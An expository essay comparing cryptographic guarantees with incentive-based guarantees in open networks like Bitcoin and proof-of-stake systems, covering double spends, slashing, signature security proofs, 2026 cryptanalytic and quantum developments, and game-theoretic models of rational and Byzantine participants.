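# Incentives versus Cryptography as Protection for Open Networks

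## Open networks and the two ways to protect them

An open network is a computer network that anyone can join, under as many names as they like, without permission or proof of identity. Engineers also call it permissionless. The best-known example is Bitcoin, a payment system described in the paper *Bitcoin* (2008) by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto. Anyone can download the software, send and receive money, and help approve other people's payments. Bitcoin has no operator who could check newcomers' identities or expel cheats.

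Designers protect open networks with cryptography, which uses mathematics to stop attackers regardless of their motives, and with rewards and penalties, which are meant to make attacks unprofitable. Bitcoin depends on both. The people who build these systems have long disagreed about how far to rely on rewards and penalties.

### Why one person can pose as thousands

Computer scientists knew how to keep many machines in agreement long before Bitcoin, but they worked with closed groups. Suppose a company copies a database onto several servers so that customers can still reach it when some fail. The company knows how many servers it owns, and it mostly worries about broken hardware and faulty software. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) explains that the company can use past failure rates to estimate *k*, the number of failures it should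 be able to survive, and then look up how many copies it needs (2*k* + 1 and 3*k* + 1 are common answers).

The company's calculation has no starting point in an open network. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) lists three difficulties: nobody knows beforehand who or how many will take part, participants come and go as they please, and each can act under any number of identities. A thief, a competitor or a hostile state may also cause failures deliberately.

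Ordinary voting fails when one participant can create many identities. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, gave this problem its usual name. A remote computer appears only as a stream of messages, and its identity is typically just a cryptographic key, so one machine can generate a thousand keys and present itself as a thousand participants. Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, this kind of forgery is always possible except under conditions that no large network meets. A test of resources, such as a puzzle that takes computing effort, limits the forgery but does not end it, because someone with fifty times the resources of the weakest accepted participant can still pass as fifty people. Bitcoin's rules therefore give participants influence in proportion to their computing power, regardless of how many identities they use.

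### What the ledger has to do

Bitcoin's participants keep a shared record of transactions, called a ledger, and consensus is their agreement on one version of it. *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos, 2024) defines two properties that the ledger needs. Persistence means that once a transaction lies deep enough in one honest participant's copy, it appears at the same place in every honest participant's copy and stays there. Liveness means that payments from honest account holders are eventually added, so an attacker cannot shut out a particular account holder. Either property would be easy to achieve alone. For example, a ledger that nobody could add to would be persistent but could not record new payments.

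Suppose Alice buys a car from Bob and pays in bitcoin. She holds a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. She writes a message that refers to the transaction that gave her the coin and names Bob's public key as the new owner, then signs it with her private key. Nakamoto defines a coin as a chain of such signatures. Bob can check every signature back through the earlier owners, and nobody can feasibly produce Alice's signature without her private key.

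So Bob knows that Alice authorised the payment, but not whether she signed another message an hour ago that gave the same coin to Carol. Both signatures would be genuine, and checking one would not reveal that the other exists. A bank deals with this by keeping the accounts itself. Nakamoto considered the equivalent for electronic coins, a central mint that checks every transaction, but rejected it because the whole money system would depend on the company running the mint. Without a mint, Bob can rule out an earlier payment only if he can see all payments and everyone agrees on their order.

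Alice therefore broadcasts her payment to the network. Miners, the participants who extend the ledger by spending computing power, collect recent payments into a batch called a block. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so the blocks form a chain in a fixed order. A miner who completes a block sends it to the others. They check that every payment is valid and that none uses a coin already spent, and they signal acceptance by starting work on the next block on top of it. Bob waits until several more blocks follow the one with his payment before he hands over the car.

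### Proof of work and the majority attack

Proof of work determines who may add a block. Miners combine the block's contents with a number and run the result through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any data into a short, random-looking string. To add the block, a miner must find a number that makes this string start with a required quantity of zeros. Miners search by trial and error, spending heavily on electricity, while anyone can check a solution with a single calculation. The rules adjust the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, even as miners add or remove equipment. A miner's chance of finding the next block is proportional to the miner's computing power, so dividing that power among a thousand names gains nothing. The successful miner collects newly issued coins and the fees on the payments in the block. If two versions of the chain compete,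 participants follow the one with the most work behind it. This is not necessarily the longer one, because the work per block can vary, as Harding points out in *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details*.

The longest-chain rule also makes an attack possible. Suppose Alice controls more than half of the computing power. When she pays Bob for the car, she secretly starts mining a second chain. It branches off just before the block with Bob's payment and sends the same coin to another of her keys. Bob sees the payment in the ledger and gives her the car. Because Alice mines faster than all the other miners together, her chain eventually becomes longer. She then publishes it, and everyone else switches to it as the rules require. The payment to Bob is no longer in the ledger, so Alice has the car and can spend the coin again.

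Such a reversal is called a double spend. Using more than half of the computing power to rewrite the ledger, or to keep chosen payments out of it, is called a majority attack. Alice took back money she had recently paid, without forging a signature. Even with all that power, she could not take coins that had never belonged to her or create more coins than the rules allow, because, as Nakamoto observed, honest participants reject any block that contains an invalid transaction.

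An attacker with less than half of the power may still catch up by luck. Let *p* be the probability that honest miners find the next block and *q* the probability that the attacker does. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (*q*/*p*)^*z* if *q* is smaller than *p*, and with certainty if it is not. For an attacker with a tenth of the power, *q*/*p* is one ninth, so each further block divides the chance by nine. Bob cannot see how long the attacker's secret chain is while he waits. Nakamoto therefore averaged over the attacker's likely progress, treating it as a Poisson variable with mean *zq*/*p*, and calculated how many blocks Bob should wait for to keep the risk below 0.1 per cent.

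| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks to wait for |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 30% | 24 |
| 40% | 89 |
| 45% | 340 |
| 50% or more | no number is enough |

Garay and colleagues consider this calculation oversimplified, since an attacker might also cause disagreement among the honest miners and so split their effort. They proved both persistence and liveness in a model that allows for such tactics. Their proof assumes that the attacker has less than half of the computing power, that signatures cannot be forged, and that messages travel much faster than miners find blocks. Bitcoin's ten-minute block interval helps satisfy the last assumption, because news of a block crosses the network in seconds.

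### Proof of stake and slashing

Proof of stake replaces computing power with coins. Participants who help extend the ledger, here called validators, lock up some of the network's own currency and gain influence in proportion to that stake. Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022. The ledger records stake publicly, whereas outsiders cannot count a miner's machines. The share an attacker needs also depends on the design. Some proof-of-stake networks follow a longest-chain rule, much as Bitcoin does, and the threshold is again one half. In others, validators vote on each block, and Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that if messages can be delayed for long and unpredictable periods, no design can guarantee agreement once attackers hold a third of the stake.

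Slashing is the confiscation of a validator's stake under the network's own rules. *STAKESURE* (2024) describes it as a penalty for conduct that provably departs from the protocol, paid out of collateral that the validator put up beforehand. The usual offence is double-signing, or signing two conflicting blocks, and the two signatures are the evidence. Budish and colleagues explain that slashing is appealing because it is supposed to take only the attacker's coins, whereas a price collapse after a successful attack on Bitcoin would hurt every holder along with the attacker. They quote an early formula of Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's lead founder, that "security comes from putting up economic value-at-loss". Slashing can take no more than the value of the staked coins. It also has to go through the network's consensus, which the attackers may control by then, a weakness that Chung and Liu-Zhang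 (2026) examine in *Too Late to Slash*.

### Honest, rational and Byzantine participants

Whether half of a network's computing power or a third of its stake is ever used against it depends on the people who hold that power or stake. Designers sort participants into three kinds. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, by Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, combined the three in one model, and *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, by Ford and Böhme (2019), defines them. Honest participants follow the rules, even when cheating would pay. Rational participants break the rules only when they expect to gain by it. Byzantine participants may do anything, including spending their own money to cause damage. The word "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, a puzzle about commanders who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. It covers broken or badly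 configured machines as well as malicious ones.

A design that allows for Byzantine participants needs a limit on their share, such as the half and the third above. Many designers would like to tolerate a larger share, and assuming that the remaining participants are rational seems to offer a way. They then try to make the rules incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by following them, given the assumed payoffs and that the others follow them too. Ford and Böhme list the attractions as simpler, more efficient systems and the hope of surviving even when few or no participants are strictly honest. Designers also turn to incentives because honesty is hard to verify. Early proofs for proof-of-stake networks assumed that honest people held most of the stake, but *Babylon* (2022) objects that nobody can verify this about validators who have come to make money. Slashing at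 least lets a designer quantify what a violation would cost validators.

### How Bitcoin combines the two protections

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, attributes Bitcoin's security to a combination of cryptography and economic incentives, and Alice's purchase shows where each applies. Authorisation relies on cryptography. Nobody can spend Bob's coins without his key, not even a foreign intelligence service or a miner with ninety per cent of the computing power. Agreement on history also uses cryptography, since the fingerprints and puzzles make it expensive to rewrite old blocks. But that expense protects Bob only while most of the computing power works on the honest chain. Cryptography can't make miners work on that chain, so Bitcoin pays them to follow the protocol. Garay and colleagues state that their proof does not show that miners have a proper incentive to do so.

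One reader of Nakamoto's proposal quickly objected on a cryptography mailing list that criminals routinely controlled 100,000 hijacked machines or more, far beyond what honest users could muster. Nakamoto answered, in the thread *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, that the honest participants together need only have more computing power than any single attacker. The 2008 paper also considers a "greedy attacker" who has more than all of them combined. This attacker could use the computing power to take back payments, as Alice did, or to mine honestly and collect new coins. Nakamoto argues that the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", because honest mining would earn more new coins than everyone else receives combined, while fraud would undermine the system and the attacker's own wealth.

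Nakamoto claims only that the incentive "may help encourage nodes to stay honest", but much depends on this claim. Budish and colleagues point out that it assumes a double spend would cause a large and permanent fall in the price of bitcoin, so that the attacker would lose most of the value of future mining rewards. Sompolinsky and Zohar, in their 2017 article *Bitcoin's Underlying Incentives*, add a point that Nakamoto did not mention. Miners now use specialised chips that are useless for other work, and someone who has spent millions of dollars on them could lose years of expected income if confidence in the currency drops, unlike a miner who rents equipment for an afternoon.

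This reasoning concerns an attacker who wants money and whose money depends on bitcoin. Critics argue that incentives protect a network only as well as its designer understands people's motives. A trader who has bet on a fall in the price, a miner who has taken a bribe and a government that wants the network gone each have an outside stake, meaning something to gain or lose from the network's behaviour that the designer's model of payoffs leaves out. They may gain more from fraud than from honest mining, although their stake does not help them forge Bob's signature. Ford and Böhme conclude that an open network cannot safely depend on rationality, and the cryptographer Silvio Micali has argued with Buterin over the value of incentives. Defenders of incentives answer that attacks are harder to profit from than they look, that penalties do deter people, and that cryptography also rests on unproved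 assumptions.

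## What a cryptographic guarantee promises and where it stops

The claim that nobody can feasibly forge Bob's signature has an exact mathematical meaning. It holds only under certain conditions, and it covers only some of the ways Bob could lose his coins.

### Forgery as a contest

Cryptographers define forgery through an imagined contest. Bob's software generates a private key and a public key and gives the public one to the attacker. The attacker may send Bob any messages, and Bob signs them. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any message Bob never signed, even gibberish. These rules favour the attacker, because a real thief can rarely choose what the victim signs.

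A number *n*, called the security parameter, sets the length of the keys. The signature scheme counts as secure if, for every attacker *A* whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n* (such as *n*^2 or *n*^10),

Probability(*A* wins) ≤ ε(*n*),

where ε is a negligible function. Polynomial running time is the theory's version of feasible computation. A function is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/*n*^*c* for every constant *c*, however large. So 1/2^*n* is negligible and 1/*n*^10 is not. At *n* = 256, 1/*n*^10 equals 1/2^80, while 1/2^*n* has already shrunk to 1/2^256. The standard is this strict so that persistence doesn't help: an attacker who repeats a feasible attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance.

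The definition covers every attacker within the computing limit, whatever their motive, including one who has bet against bitcoin and one who hates Bob. The inequality includes neither the value of Bob's coins nor the size of a bribe.

### How long guessing takes

The definition describes what happens as keys grow, so Bob cannot use it to determine whether his own key is long enough. For that, cryptographers count the steps in the best known attack. Bitcoin's private keys are 256 bits long. On an ordinary computer, the standard method for working out a private key from its public key takes about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38, which is the square root of the number of possible keys.

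Suppose an attacker can make 10^21 guesses a second, roughly the number of hashes that all Bitcoin miners together computed each second in late 2025. Making 2^128 guesses would take 3.4 × 10^17 seconds, or about 10.8 billion years. The time is the same whether Bob owns a hundred dollars' worth of bitcoin or a hundred billion. A bigger prize might pay for more machines, but even a million times as many would need 10,800 years. Adding 40 bits to the key would offset those extra machines by making the attack take about a million times longer.

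### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers cannot examine every possible attacker, so they argue indirectly that a scheme is secure, using what they call a reduction. The cryptographer interviewed in Quantum Canary's *Nguyen* explains that a scheme is secure when any efficient adversary who broke it could also break "some underlying hard problem".

Schnorr signatures, one of the two kinds that Bitcoin accepts, show how a reduction works. Bob's private key is a number *x*, and his public key is *P* = *xG*, a point on an elliptic curve. The curve is a set of points with its own rule for addition, and *xG* means a fixed point *G* added to itself *x* times. Computing *P* from *x* is quick, but the hardness assumption is that nobody can feasibly compute *x* from *P*, which is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

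To sign a message, Bob picks a fresh random number *k* and computes *R* = *kG*. He hashes *R*, *P* and the message together to get a number *e*, and publishes *R* along with *s* = *k* + *ex*, computed modulo a fixed prime. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *sG* = *R* + *eP*.

Now imagine a program that can forge Bob's signatures. A mathematician runs it until it has settled on *R*, supplies a hash value *e*₁ and receives a forgery *s*₁. The mathematician then restarts the program from the same moment, supplies a different hash value *e*₂ and receives *s*₂. Both forgeries contain the same unknown *k*, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

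*x* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The forging program can now be used to compute discrete logarithms, so if discrete logarithms are hard, no such program can exist. The argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is, and the restart works only some of the time.

### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem, or any other problem that signatures rely on, is hard. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question. People believe these problems are hard because attacks on them have failed for years, but several attacks succeeded in 2026.

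RSA, an older system than Bitcoin's, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. In 1991 its inventors' company published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring them, as Scientific American recounts. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*.

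Lu's result depended on key size. *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits of security, compared with the 128 bits usually expected of Bitcoin's keys. The result also does not affect Bitcoin's signatures, which use elliptic curves.

*Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, by kjfriedo, reports that researchers in Bochum published a faster algorithm for computing elliptic-curve discrete logarithms on ordinary computers in late October 2026. The algorithm is subexponential, meaning that its running time grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for any fixed *c* above zero. *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* (Kanno, 2026) discusses another subexponential algorithm, published on 24 November. Such an attack need not violate the formal definition, because its running time can still outgrow every polynomial, but it can weaken the protection of a fixed-length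 key. Factoring has long had subexponential attacks, which is why RSA needs keys of about 3,072 bits to match what cryptographers expected from a 256-bit curve.

On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some used in cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them.

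EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. The finding does not establish a breach of Bitcoin. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA has long known of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly that the agency dropped a 256-bit curve from its approved list in 2015. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms.

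### Quantum computers and the move to new signatures

Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to solve the discrete logarithm problem in polynomial time. Estimates of how large it must be have fallen quickly. Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues calculated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026) that breaking Bitcoin's curve would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive of the basic operations involved. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit built from many physical qubits, and the team estimated that the machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits in total. *How Close Is the Quantum Threat?* (2026) compares this design, which would take about nine minutes, with one published the same day by researchers at Oratomic,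 Caltech and Berkeley. The second design would need as few as 10,000 neutral-atom qubits but would take about ten days.

The running time determines which coins are at risk. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of the owner's public key, and the key itself becomes visible when the owner spends. A ten-day attack threatens coins whose keys are already public, about 6.9 million bitcoin according to Radar Digital's *Coinbase proposes post-quantum migration of Bitcoin* (2026). A nine-minute attack might also intercept a payment before it enters the ledger, since Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes.

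No such machine exists. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the best current quantum computers at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and an attack that needs half a million would take 400 to 500 times as many. The neutral-atom design would need only about ten times as many, although comparing qubit counts ignores error rates and speed. *Quantum Horizon* also finds that quantum computers threaten signatures but not mining, because they gain too little on hash puzzles to matter.

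On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers made post-quantum replacements for Bitcoin's signatures their top priority. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues (2026) promise draft proposals by the end of January 2027 and report that they know of no concrete attack. Bitcoin's users would then have to adopt the changes, and owners would probably have to move their coins to new addresses. Crypto Briefing's *Bitcoin Core developers prioritize post-quantum signature proposals by January* (2026) raises the problem of coins whose owners never move them. An existing draft, BIP-361, would gradually retire the old signatures. No mathematical proof can determine whether the network should freeze the unmoved coins or leave them open to theft.

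The replacements rest on hardness assumptions too. Several US standards use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and on 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems of this kind. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time is *n*^O(log *n*) when one dimension of the problem is fixed. That grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The same assessment finds that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard keys. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack gains its advantage only when *n* is extremely large, whereas the standards fix it at 256, 512 or 1,024.

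### Bugs, stolen keys and coerced owners

The forgery contest assumes that Bob's software follows the scheme exactly, and one small mistake can reveal his key. If the software uses the same "random" number *k* for two messages, anyone can calculate *x* from the two published signatures, using the subtraction from the proof above. In August 2013 thieves stole coins from Bitcoin wallets on Android phones after a faulty random-number generator repeated values in this way. Bitcoin used a different signature formula at the time, ECDSA, but there too a repeated *k* reveals the key without anyone having to solve a discrete logarithm.

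Replacing a doubtful hardness assumption also means writing new code. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026), a study of software for one of the lattice-based signature standards, considers whether programmers now make fewer dangerous errors than in 2021. It observes that new code is appearing faster than ever and "is often buggy", though better review and testing may make up for this. Ryan likewise warns users of lattice systems that a mistake made while rushing to change their keys is a greater risk than Anthropic's attack.

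A thief can also copy the private key from Bob's laptop. The definition does not cover this, because it gives the attacker the public key but not the private key. It also does not cover an extortionist who threatens Bob until he signs. In the contest, Bob signs whatever the attacker requests and none of those signatures counts as a forgery, and a payment he signs under threat is likewise mathematically valid.

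People's motives matter once a person holds the key, because a bribe can buy a real signature from an employee with access to the company's key, even though it cannot buy a forged one. An owner can reduce the risk by requiring, for example, signatures from three of five people, so that a criminal must bribe three of them. The mathematics ensures that two signatures are not enough, but it cannot ensure that the keyholders will refuse a bribe.

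### A valid history may not be the only one

Computer scientists have extended cryptographic protection from single signatures to whole computations. A zero-knowledge proof can convince Bob that someone followed a set of rules without revealing the private data involved. A network could attach such a proof to its ledger to show that every payment since the beginning was valid. Nexus' *Honesty in Crypto*, based on a 2025 talk in Buenos Aires by a cryptographer who has spent decades working on these proofs, explains what the proofs do not settle.

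In Alice's double spend, every signature on both the published chain and the secret one is genuine, neither chain spends the coin twice, and every block carries a correct proof of work. Alice could therefore attach a validity proof to either chain. As the Nexus essay observes, if two valid branches exist, "you can prove the correctness of both". Bob's proof covers the chain he has seen and remains correct when Alice publishes the other one, so it does not rule out a competing valid chain.

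A validity proof also cannot show whether a participant is withholding something. The published chain will pass every check even if a miner has kept a block secret or is leaving out Carol's payments. In Garay and colleagues' terms, the proof establishes neither persistence nor liveness. The essay concludes that designers must also reason about security in other ways, including by analyzing participants' incentives.

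The essay also questions the label "honest". A protocol can only check whether a participant follows its rules, and only when the participant can demonstrate it. A computer may break the rules because of a software fault, and a company that runs one may have dozens of employees, so the chance that someone corrupts it changes over time. The essay praises Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden for showing that penalties can discourage conflicting histories when only a third of the stake is honest, whereas the classic guarantee needs more than two thirds. But it questions why anyone should assume that even a third is honest.

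### Whether "guarantee" is a fair word

Cryptographers prove conditional statements. If the discrete logarithm problem is hard, and the hash function behaves as the proof assumes, then no feasible attacker can forge a Schnorr signature except with negligible probability. That condition remains a conjecture. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a cr.yp.to blog post whose subtitle refers to "many differences between marketing and reality", disagrees with a defender of lattice systems who had cited an asymptotic reduction as grounds for confidence.

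At real key sizes, a reduction can guarantee less security than it seems to. The Schnorr proof turns a forger who computes *q* hashes and succeeds with probability ε into a discrete-logarithm solver that succeeds with probability only about ε^2/*q*. This loss does not matter as *n* grows, but at 256 bits it can leave the proven security well below what engineers assume, even if nobody knows an attack that exploits the difference. Calling the proof a "guarantee" is fair if its conditions are also stated, but applying the word to a wallet, a ledger or a company that uses the scheme is misleading.

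A guarantee based on incentives is also conditional, but its condition concerns people's payoffs and is harder to test. Anyone can attack a published mathematical problem, and readers can easily check a solution, for example by multiplying Lu's two primes and comparing the result with RSA-260. Nobody can publish a similar challenge for the assumption that no miner would gain more from fraud than from honest mining. Outsiders can estimate the cost of machines and look up validators' stakes, but a bet against the currency may be held in a private account, and its owner has good reason to hide it.

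Secrecy can also hide a failed hardness assumption. If Wang's theory is right, the public relied on 256-bit curves for more than a decade after the NSA learned how to attack them. Even researchers who announce their results may withhold details. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that the Google team behind the March estimate published a zero-knowledge proof of its quantum circuits' properties instead of the circuits themselves. Other researchers openly published a comparable construction in June. A broken assumption can also do more damage than a single bribed miner, since the same method would work on every coin whose public key is visible.

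Cryptographers guard against such surprises by making keys longer than needed to resist the best known attack. HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic model found a better attack in 60 hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38. For the larger HAWK-512, it fell from 2^150 to 2^108, which is about four trillion times less work but still too much for the attack to be practical.

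The Cryptography Incident Review Group also encourages designers to combine schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery does not defeat both. Designers who rely on incentives can add a margin too, by raising the reward for honesty or the penalty for fraud. But to know whether the margin is large enough, they need an upper limit on what an attacker could gain, including from bets and bribes outside the network.

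## What an incentive guarantee promises and what it assumes

An incentive guarantee is a theorem about a game. The designer lists the participants, the moves each can make and the payoff each receives from every combination of moves, then proves that nobody would gain by breaking the rules. The proof can be as rigorous as any in cryptography, but it applies to a real network only if the listed payoffs match the participants' actual payoffs.

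### Nash equilibrium and incentive compatibility

Let *h*ᵢ be the strategy in which participant *i* follows the rules, let *h*₋ᵢ mean that everyone else follows them too, and let *u*ᵢ be *i*'s payoff. The rules are incentive-compatible if, for every participant *i* and every other strategy *d* open to *i*,

*u*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ, *h*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*d*, *h*₋ᵢ).

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash: no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

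*SettleFL* (2026) uses this definition for a system that pays people who help train a machine-learning model. One participant, the aggregator, posts results that the others may challenge, and the network fines an aggregator who has tampered with them. The proof depends on one condition, that the fine exceeds the transaction fee a challenger pays. Otherwise the others would not bother to check, and the aggregator could cheat safely.

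In *Software and Bounded Rationality*, Buterin (2014) gives a similar argument for Bitcoin. A miner who wants to deviate can stop mining, mine on a block that is not at the head of the longest chain, or try to produce an invalid block. The first choice earns nothing. The other two produce a block that nobody else will build on, so its reward never becomes part of the accepted ledger. The argument holds without altruism as long as the other miners stay on the longest chain. If those miners all agreed to change a rule, a lone miner would do best to go along with them, and Kroll, Davey and Felten found infinitely many equilibria of this kind.

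The inequality covers only the deviations that the designer has listed. Buterin counted three, but a miner can also keep a newly found valid block secret for a while, so that other miners waste their effort on blocks that will lose. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of game-theoretic models for cryptocurrencies, cite this tactic, known as selfish mining, as evidence that early equilibrium results for Bitcoin left out realistic behaviour. Researchers can discover a missing move by studying the published rules, but they can't discover a missing payoff that way.

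### How it differs from a cryptographic guarantee

The attacker in the forgery contest has limited computing power and may want anything, whereas a player in the usual game-theoretic model, as Azouvi and Hicks point out, has unlimited computing power and wants one particular thing.

An incentive guarantee is the ordinary guarantee of security against malicious attackers, limited to attackers with particular incentives. *But Why Does It Work?* (Badertscher, Garay and colleagues, 2018) calls a protocol secure against a given set of incentives if an attacker with those incentives has no reason to make it depart from its specification. The paper shows that requiring this for every possible set of incentives gives the ordinary definition of security.

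Designers accept the narrower promise because it lets them build things that are otherwise impossible. For example, no protocol can keep participants in agreement against an arbitrary attacker who controls half of them or more. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues found that this limit and several others do not apply when the attacker has certain natural preferences.

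Researchers disagree, however, about which preferences to assume. *Slow and Steady* (2026) lists five kinds of payoff in the literature on blockchains: coins earned, coins earned minus costs, a share of all the coins paid out, that share minus costs, and payoffs that include deposits and penalties. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a miner earns 30 of every 100 coins and could spend the equivalent of 1 coin to make rival miners lose 10. This would lower the miner's profit by 1 coin but raise its share from 30 per cent to 33 per cent (30 of the remaining 90), so a miner who cares about profit would refuse and one who cares about share would accept.

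### A validator with an outside bet

Suppose a validator has locked up 100 coins as stake. Following the rules earns 5 coins. An attack on the ledger would bring in 20 coins, but the network would then slash the whole stake. The validator compares

honesty: 5

attack: 20 − 100 = −80.

Honesty is better by 85 coins, and the designer can correctly state that the rules are incentive-compatible.

Now suppose the validator has also made a bet outside the network that pays *X* if the attack succeeds. The attack is then worth *X* − 80, which is more than the 5 from honesty when *X* exceeds 85. If the bet pays 90, for example, the validator gets 10 from attacking. The designer's proof is still correct for validators with the listed payoffs, but it doesn't apply to this one, whose payoffs are different.

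In general, if the stake is *S*, the reward for honesty is *R* and the gain inside the network is *G*, the attack is profitable once the outside gain *X* exceeds *S* + *R* − *G*. Doubling the stake to 200 raises this threshold from 85 to 185. The stake therefore protects the network only against attackers whose outside gain is below the threshold, whereas the guarantee against forged signatures has no such threshold.

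### Four premises

To apply the calculation to a real network, a designer has to assume four things about the participants and their surroundings.

The model must list everything that participants gain or lose. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) defines a validator's payoff as rewards from the protocol, plus bribes from the attacker, plus a share of any double-spent coins, minus slashed stake. This formula includes bribes, which many models leave out, but it has no term for a validator's bet on a fall in the currency's price, or for the satisfaction of wrecking a network the validator dislikes.

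Participants must also know these payoffs and act on them. A penalty cannot deter a validator who does not know about it, and people who do know may respond in ways the designer did not expect. Azouvi and Hicks recall an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which a nursery began fining parents who collected their children late. Parents treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and came even later. When the nursery dropped the fine, their lateness did not fall back to its earlier level.

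The third premise is that participants act separately, without side payments. The lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describe a game in which this matters. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each receives 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two receive 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to nothing, but two players who switch together double their payoff. Similarly, in a network where an attack needs a third of the stake, a small validator usually cannot profit by attacking alone, so a designer may easily prove that honesty is an equilibrium without learning whether a cartel could profit from an attack.

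Finally, the guarantee assumes that someone carries out the penalties. If the network slashes the attacking validator only with probability *p*, the attack earns 20 − 100*p* coins on average, which is more than honesty earns whenever *p* is below 15 per cent, even without an outside bet. If *p* is 50 per cent, an outside gain of more than 35 coins makes the attack more profitable than honesty, compared with 85 when slashing is certain.

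### Counting unpredictable participants as faults

Computer scientists have tried to prove results that rely less on these premises. Aiyer and colleagues developed their Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational model in 2005 for groups whose members store backup copies of one another's files, such as 500 students in a dormitory. A student might store backups on other students' disks but delete the backups they stored on hers to save space. If the designer counted every selfish student as Byzantine, the number of faults could easily exceed what any protocol can tolerate. But if the designer assumed that everyone was selfish and rational, a single broken computer could disrupt the system.

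The model therefore allows up to (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* members to be Byzantine and treats all the others as rational, without requiring anyone to be altruistic. Aiyer and colleagues define two kinds of success. Under the stricter definition, every rational member does best by following the protocol exactly. Under the looser definition, rational members may take shortcuts, but the system still works correctly whatever shortcuts they choose.

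The backup system gives members a reason to be honest by using signed messages as evidence. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove the offence. A failure to reply is harder to punish, because nobody can prove to a third party that a message was never sent. Members therefore refuse to serve anyone who fails to reply and give extra work to those who reply late. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten computers in under four minutes and could recover the data after three of them failed.

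The model also covers outside stakes, because it counts anyone with a payoff unknown to the designer as Byzantine, including someone who values harm to the system. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) similarly notes that honest and Byzantine participants may be maximising some payoff of their own, and reserves "rational" for those who maximise their direct payoff from the game. The designer therefore has to assume only that fewer than about a third of the members have an outside stake, rather than that none do. This much weaker assumption is reasonable for broken disks, which usually fail one at a time, but less reasonable for a profitable bet, which any number of validators can make at once.

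Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational members have a known payoff function, do not collude, and will follow a Nash equilibrium if the protocol provides one. In their model, a trusted authority decides who may join, which makes the limit on Byzantine members plausible and allows real-world punishments such as fines. They say they are not designing for networks with open membership.

### Coalitions and unexpected payoffs

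A year later, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) extended the Nash equilibrium to groups in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. They call an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* participants can benefit even one member by deviating together. They chose such a strict test because a member who gains a great deal could pay the others to take part. An equilibrium is *t*-immune if up to *t* participants can do anything without lowering the payoffs of the rest.

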